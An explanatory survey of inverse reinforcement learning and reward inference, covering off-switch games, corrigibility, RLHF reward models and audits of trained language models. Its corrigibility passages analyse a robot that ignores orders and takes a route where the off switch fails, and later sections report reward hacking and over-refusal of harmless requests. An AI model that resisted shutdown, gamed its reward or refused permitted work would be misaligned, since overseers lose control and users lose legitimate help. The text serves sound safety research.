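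Worst-case planning also needs a baseline for measuring reward. If one option's features are all zero, the robot will choose that option unless the other scores higher under every candidate reward. Using the feature totals from training as the baseline worked best in these tests, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones.

The method avoids anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid something valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions will work better, much as Villin and colleagues' learner used its uncertainty to choose the next environment. The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants.

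### Bounding the loss without a prior

Often there is no good basis for a prior. Lazzati and Metelli need only the set of rewards that fit the data, and they choose the output x that minimises

the largest value of loss(r, x) over all rewards r in the set

The output x can be a policy, a prediction or a reward, and loss(r, x) is the error it would cause if r were the true reward. If the true reward is in the set, the actual loss cannot exceed the maximum of loss(r, x) over all rewards r in the set.

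In their example, a simulated person values three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to predict how much more return this person gets from a policy that always steers right than from one that always steers left. Its feedback consists of six demonstrations and comparisons. Across all the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner predicts the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary one of these rewards could be wrong by up to 1.64.

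The range includes zero, so the feedback does not even determine which policy the person prefers. The size of the bound shows that the learner needs more feedback before anyone relies on the answer.

When the output is itself a reward, the choice with the smallest worst-case error is the centre of the set of candidates. This centre can lie outside the set, so the chosen reward may be inconsistent with the data.

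The guarantee doesn't depend on how plausible each candidate is. A puddle penalty of 20 would influence the choice as much at a probability of 2% as at 50%. The guarantee can also be hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm compares two policies efficiently, but they note that no single simple algorithm covers every use.

### Training against the worst reward

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) aim for task success instead of the highest possible return. They define a task partly by which policies are acceptable, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable one.

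Suppose a policy on the original small grid is acceptable if it reaches the goal, and the only policies are the dry route, the wet route and standing still. With a puddle penalty of 5, their returns are 7.29, 2.79 and 0. With no penalty, they are 7.29, 7.29 and 0. Both rewards are task-aligned, although only one can be the true reward. With a penalty of 20, the wet route returns −10.7, which is less than standing still, so that reward is misaligned even though its best policy reaches the goal. A demonstrator's true reward can therefore be misaligned too, as Zhou and Li acknowledge.

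The learner doesn't know which rewards are aligned, so it keeps all those under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as the best policy. A threshold δ decides how near is near enough. The agent then looks for a policy π that minimises its largest regret:

min over π of [ max over r in the set of Regret(π, r) ]

Regret is fairer than return here, because a candidate that gives low rewards to everything would otherwise dominate the worst case. In practice, the method trains two agents and a reward network together:

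1. Train a rival agent to maximise the current reward, which estimates the best possible return.
2. Train the main agent on the same reward, using its own experience and the rival's.
3. Change the reward to widen the gap between the two, with a penalty if the demonstrations no longer fit well enough.
4. Repeat, and keep the main agent.

Zhou and Li (2023) had already worked out a small case by hand in *PAGAR*. The task is to visit each of two states with a probability of at least 50%, which requires choosing a particular first action between 50% and 70% of the time. The reward that best fits the demonstrations assigns value to only one of the states, so its optimal policy always takes that action and reaches the other state less than 25% of the time. Minimising the largest regret succeeds once δ is low enough to admit rewards that fit less well.

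Zhou and Li tested the method in mazes where objects move between episodes and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, the method needed less practice to reach high scores than GAIL or its variant VAIL. With a single demonstration, it still learned faster than VAIL. In a transfer test, they recorded ten demonstrations in one kind of maze and trained agents in three others, where the method again beat the alternatives.

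The reward in the transfer test kept changing while the agent practised in the new maze, so the result does not show that a frozen reward would transfer. The score measured only whether and how efficiently the agent reached the target, which is what the method is meant to achieve. In simulated robot tasks where the dynamics stayed the same, adding the method to an earlier algorithm raised scores from 81 to 93 for HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 for the ant, but made no difference for a two-legged walker.

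The guarantee requires that the set contain a task-aligned reward and that some policy have low regret under every reward in the set. If the threshold δ is too strict, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and if δ is too loose, there may be no policy with low regret under all the rewards. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting δ according to how well the agent performs. This is reasonable when someone can recognise success, but it uses information that the demonstrations do not provide.

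### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

All these agents must act on the evidence they already have. In an assistance game, the agent tries to maximise a person's reward. The person knows the reward and acts alongside the agent, so the agent can get more evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot keeps a probability for each shape and updates it after each block the person places.

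In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 5 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −10, and the person knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Action worth 5 | Action worth −10 | Average |
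|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Waiting is better by 2 because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. In general, the incentive to wait is

E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action and p(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

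The robot's uncertainty about the reward is not enough by itself to change how it should plan. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from their choice and could plan with the average reward as before.

The robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. In the example, it should stop waiting for permission if the person answers wrongly more than a third of the time. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, that threshold would fall to 2%. Not deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

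Larger assistance games are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in a version of Minecraft without knowing the goal in advance. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The assistant therefore depends on a model of how people respond, and that model can be wrong.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

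The argument for deferring relies on the true reward being among the robot's candidates. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows how obedience can fail when it is not. A robot that acts on an inferred reward can follow an order only if some candidate makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose the robot weighs two features, on which moving back scores (−1, −1), standing still (0, 0) and moving forward (1, 1). No pair of weights makes standing still better than both other actions. If the person orders the robot to stand still because of a third feature it does not know about, the robot will treat the order as a mistake.

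In general, Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They recommend including too many features rather than too few. This advice is sensible for features that designers can list, but a feature may be missing because nobody thought of it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where one wrong sign in a robot's reward formula makes the off switch fail. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The robot learns about θ from the person's orders, as it should, but in 10% of cases a programming error has given it the formula 2 + 52θ.

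Under the wrong formula, the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the person says can change the robot's choice. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot expects a return of 0 from shutting down. The person loses 50 whenever the formula is wrong and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever orders they give. The earlier theorems don't apply, because they assume the robot's beliefs are correct.

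If the designers instead program the robot to obey every shutdown order, the person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, the faulty version takes that route and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, and a reward equal to what it would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

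Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component, not on a complete and correct set of possible rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function meets five standard requirements for accepting correction in a class of environments where agents can tamper with their own rewards. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers the task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Designers would still have to write those safety rewards correctly but, as in Carey's proposal, would not need to list every reward a person might have.

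## Studies of reward inference in language models

Developers who train language models on human judgements usually do settle on a single inferred reward. It takes the form of a reward model, which is a language model altered to output one score for a whole answer instead of a probability for each possible next word. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

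1. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. The reward model trains on many such choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with an answer's score in place of a trajectory's return.
3. The language model trains to earn high scores, often with an algorithm called PPO, and pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour.

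If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the third step maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n selection is a simpler use of the same scores. The language model writes n answers, the developer keeps the one with the highest score, and the language model itself stays unchanged.

### A number that depends only on the prompt

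Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so their choices cannot show whether the answers to one prompt deserve higher scores overall than the answers to another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this ambiguity as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 2 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 predicts that annotators will pick the first 73% of the time. If the scores were 102 and 101, the prediction would be the same, because C(x) cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Best-of-n selection would also keep the same answer.

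Reinforcement learning is equally unaffected. As in Luo and colleagues' drawer example, the policy that maximises the penalised score is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/λ), so the policy does not change. This is potential shaping in its simplest form. If a whole answer counts as one action and the episode then ends, the final state has zero potential and shaping just subtracts Φ(x).

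Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this fact. Solving the last equation for the score gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model.

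The ambiguity is greater for individual words. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats each token (a word or part of one) as an action and studies models fine-tuned to copy expert answers. Under standard assumptions, a token's log-probability equals its reward plus a shaping term, V(text after the token) − V(text before it). When the log-probabilities are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus V(x), so again only a prompt-dependent number is unknown. But a single token's log-probability does not show whether the token itself is rewarded or only leads to text that is.

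C(x) also causes problems when developers combine several reward models. For example, they might take the lower of two models' scores as a precaution. If one model adds 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt, the lower score always comes from the other model, and the precaution has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this with a small training penalty that pushes each model's scores for the two answers in a pair to add up to zero.

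### Similar accuracy, different choices

If the comparisons left only C(x) undetermined, reward models trained on the same data would always rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

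The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the kind they were trained on. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with annotators about summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot replies and at every model size.

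Models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so these models still had much in common, and some of the rival answers may have been equally good. But models with different pretraining also scored the chosen answer significantly lower than the model that chose it did, so part of its high score was probably an error specific to that model. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak.

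This is mainly a coverage problem, because the annotators compared ordinary answers while selection and training favour unusual ones. Averaging five reward models helped, as it did in McKinney and colleagues' grid. In one best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high.

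Averaging the reward models' scores did not remove the errors that all the models shared. After reinforcement learning on the chatbot task, about half the replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the annotators' data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so disagreement between the models could not reveal the errors.

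### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Pairwise accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some errors matter far more than others. A reward model that ranks 16 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, yet best-of-16 selection picks the worst answer. If a second reward model's only mistake is to reverse the order of the six worst answers, it has the same accuracy, but selection still picks the best answer.

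Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They optimised a policy against each copy and recorded the policy's gain in true reward as a fraction of the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

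The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, but copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The most informative test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n selection, and the best answers with middling ones for PPO, which moves further towards high-scoring answers. Randomly reversed labels are simpler than real annotators' mistakes, so accuracy may predict less when the errors are systematic.

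In a larger study, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a closer relationship for best-of-n selection. Their test asks a reward model to pick the right answer from four for each of 1,865 prompts. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The study measured quality by benchmark performance rather than true reward, so this figure is not directly comparable with Wen and colleagues' 0.75.

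The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Its average benchmark score started at 54.1 and rose to about 60.3, the score DPO had achieved, with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on their test. The results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model was among the best on the test. Training on unfamiliar prompts also made the results worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model.

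Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model does not guarantee efficient training. It can rank every answer correctly but give nearly identical scores to the answers the language model is likely to write, with large differences only for answers that almost never occur. The language model then gets hardly any signal about what to change.

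They measure this by the variance of the scores across the language model's own answers. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold fall in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The variance depends on which language model writes the answers, so the same reward model can train one language model efficiently and another very slowly. This may partly explain why a matching base model helped in Malik and colleagues' tests.

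In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward if the imperfect one separated the scores of likely answers more clearly. This result concerns the speed of training. A less accurate reward still leaves the language model more room to raise its score without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking.

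### What the reward model brings from pretraining

Studies since 2023 have traced some of the disagreement between reward models to systematic effects of the base model. In 2023, the disagreement could still have been attributed to the random seed. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from many base models on the same small dataset and found that their performance varied significantly.

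*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared the values of reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of base models. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then compared the kinds of words that scored highest and lowest. The values differed systematically between the two families, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. In the terms of the earlier proofs, many reward functions fit the training comparisons, and pretraining largely determines which of them the model learns.

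Reward models can also differ when they share a base model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models used the same frozen copy of Gemma-2B and the same training data, and only their final scoring layers were trained separately. Their scores still differed by more than constant offsets, so the harmless C(x) cannot explain the disagreement.

What a reward model learns about one topic can affect its scores on others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons that favoured harmful answers. The models then also preferred harmful answers when scoring responses to general, open-ended questions. A control that learned a harmless preference about politeness showed no such spread, and ordinary language models fine-tuned on the harmful comparisons were much less affected than the reward models.

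One recent response is to use rubrics, which leave less for the reward model to infer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers list the properties they want, score an answer on each and combine the scores. A rubric narrows the set of possible rewards, but like the features in earlier sections, it covers only properties that someone thought to list.

### Inferring the objective of a trained model

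A developer can inspect a reward model by looking at the scores it gives. A finished language model doesn't produce such scores, and it may have learned something other than what its reward model rewarded. Three studies use IRL to infer an objective from a language model's answers: *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

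All three studies train a base model on a known reward, then try to infer that reward by comparing the trained model's answers with the base model's. They treat the trained model's answer as the preferred one in every pair.

| Study | Models | Data | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Seven, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Short continuations of web text that often turns toxic; also a chatbot helpfulness dataset | A toxicity classifier; for helpfulness, an existing reward model |
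| Patel and colleagues | Four, with 135 to 410 million parameters | 20,000 pairs of continuations for each model, from the same web text | The same toxicity classifier |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Pairs of chatbot answers, with little improvement beyond 50,000 | Five existing reward models |

Bou and colleagues divide an audit into three stages:

1. Infer a probability distribution over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text, and the Bradley–Terry model links it to the pairs.
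2. Check whether the distribution is trustworthy. The data arrive in five batches, and the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. The posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and the uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar text.
3. Train the base model on the average inferred reward, and compare the result with a model trained on the true reward.

The inferred reward ranked 75% of the toxicity pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the helpfulness data, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%, so the larger model made almost no difference there.

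To test the second stage, the researchers inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts. The uncertainty of the inferred reward distinguished the affected answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier alone. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training data. This correlation is largely built into the method, because the reward is a weighted sum with independent uncertainty about each weight, so its variance grows as the features move away from their average, whatever the true reward is.

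In the third stage, rewards from the second batch onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The reward from the first batch led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Ranking accuracy might not have revealed this problem, since in a separate comparison, a reward inferred in one round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% for a reward inferred in five rounds.

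### Narrower is not always closer

Bou and colleagues treat a narrower posterior as evidence of less ambiguity. Their measure, the log determinant of the posterior's covariance, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. The drop looks large because the determinant combines every weight. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation, the typical variance of a weight fell by about 29%.

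Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. If the two versions used the same data, the extra narrowing came from the approximation rather than additional evidence. A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward, as it can when the discount factor is wrong.

Patel and colleagues designed failure-aware IRL to narrow the set of candidate reward functions. The method finds pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or barely separates. A second scoring component trains only on these failures and must separate the two answers by a wider margin. The threshold for what counts as a failure falls during training, so the method handles clear errors before subtle ones.

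Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements leave a smaller set of possible rewards. This follows almost at once, since adding a requirement can only remove candidates. The proof does not show that the true reward is in the smaller set. Suppose the trained model wrote the more toxic of two continuations. That continuation is still labeled as preferred, so a learner close to the true reward contradicts the label and flags the pair as a failure. If the learner is then forced to reverse its ranking by a wide margin, the true reward is excluded. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

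They tried the method with two standard forms of IRL. For Pythia-410M, they measured how well each inferred reward classifies text (AUC, higher is better) and how far it is from the true reward (a simplified STARC distance from 0 to 2, lower is better).

| Pairs given extra attention | AUC, maximum entropy | Distance, maximum entropy | AUC, maximum margin | Distance, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
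| None | 0.885 | 0.709 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Failures identified with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failures identified from the reward's own margins | 0.922 | 0.822 | 0.898 | 0.850 |

The best classifier (AUC 0.922) was further from the true reward than ordinary IRL was. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but their figures show the opposite. Only the version with toxicity labels came closer than ordinary IRL, and auditors of real models would often lack such labels. Some of the distance may be harmless, because the measure subtracts one average for the whole dataset, so it counts differences in C(x) as errors.

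The method improved task success. When the researchers retrained a 360-million-parameter model on the inferred rewards, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward.

### Looking for the cause of reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues want to find out which parts of an inferred reward encourage reward hacking. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the base model, and a reward network learns to pick out the trained model's answer:

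P(answer i is from the trained model) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)), summing over all five answers

As in DPO, Z(x) cancels. This makes the method practical, but it also means that the network cannot learn C(x).

The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five true rewards, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. The inferred reward ordered about 86% of pairs correctly. C(x) cannot explain the remaining errors, because it never affects the order of two answers to the same prompt.

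The researchers next use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features, to break each inferred reward score into a sum of feature contributions. They then take answers already known to be examples of reward hacking and flag any feature that raises the reward on these answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual.

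In a model that wrote needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. In a model that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Across three settings, the combined contribution of the flagged features identified hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simpler signals such as length or the original reward.

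Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so it is better suited to explaining a kind of hacking that someone has already noticed than to discovering a new one.

### Whether matching behaviour proves the objective

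Bou and colleagues count an audit as successful if a model trained on the inferred reward behaves like one trained on the true reward. They conclude that their method recovers "a faithful and functional representation of the LLM's true alignment objective". But a low toxicity rate is weak evidence that the two rewards match, because a reward that penalised only swear words could also lower the rate considerably.

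Patel and colleagues also measure the distance to the true reward, which is a better test, and the results disagreed with their other measures. Beigi and colleagues are more careful in their claims. They acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy and say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. But they call the inferred and true rewards "functionally equivalent" after retraining models on the inferred ones. GPT-4 preferred the retrained models' answers to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

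Their own comparison with other methods shows how little this proves about the reward:

| Method | True reward earned | Preferred to the original trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Copying the trained model's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the inferred reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50% |

DPO reproduced the behaviour best, and it did so without building a separate reward model. Beigi and colleagues explain that they wanted a reward they could take apart and were not trying to beat DPO. But if a method can match the behaviour this well without a separate reward, a good match is weak evidence that a separately inferred reward is the right one.

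A perfect match would be stronger evidence. If the trained model is exactly the best policy for its penalised reward, then by the formula for r(x, y), its full set of probabilities determines the reward up to C(x) and the scale λ. But an auditor sees only a sample of the model's answers, not all of its probabilities.

Suppose the base model writes a certain answer once in a billion attempts. Two candidate rewards both assign 0 to every other answer, but the first assigns 0 to this answer and the second assigns it 5. With λ = 1, the best policy under the second reward writes this answer about once in seven million attempts, which is still too rare for any realistic audit to distinguish the two rewards. If a developer later reused the second reward with λ = 0.1, the best policy would write this answer almost every time.

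## What human behaviour can show about human values

Researchers who infer a language model's objective can practise on a model whose reward they chose. Nobody can choose a person's reward, so researchers can only check whether an inferred reward predicts what that person does next.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) reported an early success in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers by GPS for 12 weeks and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving. Their model of the road network had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

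The reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, which count the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on each number of lanes, as well as the turns of each kind. Every weight is a cost, and the weights stay the same whatever the destination. The behavioural model applies to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(−cost of the route)

Routes with equal reward are therefore equally likely. The Boltzmann policy compares actions one step at a time, so it can assign different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first turn, the policy gives those two 25% each and the third 50%.

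| Model | Share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann policy | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same group, added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, to account for any reasons for drivers' choices that were missing from the data. Given the destination, the new model predicted the driver's next turn correctly 93.2% of the time. The best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before was right 86.2% of the time, and random guessing 46.4%. The share of distance predicted correctly rose to 82.6%, although part of that gain may come from training on 80% of the trips instead of 20%.

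### What the routes leave open

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict drivers' behaviour and give route advice, and they called recovering a driver's exact weights an ill-posed problem. They also acknowledged that their model need not represent stress to imitate a driver's avoidance of stressful routes.

The model has a separate feature for each road, so it can predict that drivers will avoid a certain bridge without identifying the reason. Suppose it gives the bridge a penalty equivalent to 60 seconds of travel. The drivers might dislike the potholes, the height or the passengers' complaints. All these explanations predict the same routes until the city repairs the potholes. Drivers who minded only the potholes would then return to the bridge, but the inferred penalty would still be 60 seconds.

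Potential shaping is possible here too. If each direction of every road has its own penalty, we can add one second for each metre climbed and subtract one for each metre descended. All routes between the same two points have the same net climb, so we couldn't learn from any number of trips whether drivers mind hills in this way. The training method discourages large weights, which would favour one answer over the other, but for reasons unrelated to the drivers.

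The researchers also fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, and their survey suggests that this can hide a lot of variation in preferences. They asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under all six. Pooled weights can predict a group's choices fairly well without describing what any member cares about.

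### Beliefs, reflexes and delay

Navigation is a favourable case for inferring values because experienced drivers know the roads and the map shows their options. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give examples of how inference can fail elsewhere. In one, someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant cannot explain the trip as a wish for coffee, so it may infer that the person enjoys walking. It may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

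Even deciding what counts as an action can require a theory of the mind. If a passenger attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about the pilot's values. A learner that trains on video has to decide whether to treat the blow as a choice, but the video doesn't show the mental process that would determine whether it was one.

Biases about time cause a subtler error. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work has a reward of −1 on any day, and the finished paper has a reward of 5. A rational person would write it on the first day, because there is a tiny penalty for lateness. But Alice divides any reward, positive or negative, that is d days away by 1 + d, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Working today counts as −1, but working tomorrow counts as only −0.5, so she waits, and the next day she makes the same comparison. On day 9 she can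 no longer postpone the work. If the reward for the finished paper arrives on day 10, it now seems worth 2.5, so she writes the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on a similar case. After Alice had waited six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimality was very confident that she cared less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned almost to where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as random noise. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care.

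### A wrong preference that predicts well

Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, while one that identifies the goal but misjudges the timing of two tasks predicts only 98.

Scoring the learners by the probability they assign to the record may not help. Suppose the first learner gives boring work a 99% chance every day. It then assigns the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.37%. If the second learner gives each day's actual activity a 94% chance, it assigns the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.21%. A method that prefers the higher probability will wrongly choose the first learner. The mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first learner predicts that the person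 will ignore it.

Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to expect that a learner with the right goal will also predict finer details, such as which boring tasks the person chooses, but they don't think this is guaranteed. They cite language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models that used the tree structure described by linguistic theory.

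The available records make long-term goals even harder to find, because many are brief snapshots of different people. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate and 4% away. Websites record the same people for years, but only what they do online. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job it led to.

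More data cannot resolve every case. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but Steinhardt and Evans would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They argue that people recognise addiction from their own experience, and that standard IRL would not infer Bob's values even from unlimited data about hypothetical situations. This is an everyday version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Someone could still insist that Bob values smoking, and his behaviour could not prove them wrong.

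One partial remedy is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. A learner would then predict considered choices instead of ordinary ones. However, Steinhardt and Evans regard it as an open problem to turn this idea into a safe and practical algorithm.

### Bounded tasks and full values

How much these errors matter depends on what the system is for. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two extremes. A narrow learner infers that its user wants to schedule an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating new ones. An ambitious learner infers the user's very long-term goals well enough to keep pursuing them if the user died.

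Success at a bounded task is fair evidence that a system has learned what the user wants. In such a task, the user can recognise a good result, future cases resemble past ones, and most mistakes are small enough to correct. Suppose a route planner satisfies its users on each of 1,000 randomly chosen trips. We can then be 95% confident that it will fail on fewer than about 0.3% of similar trips. This holds whatever reward the planner assigns to bridges or hills, because the test directly measures what the users need.

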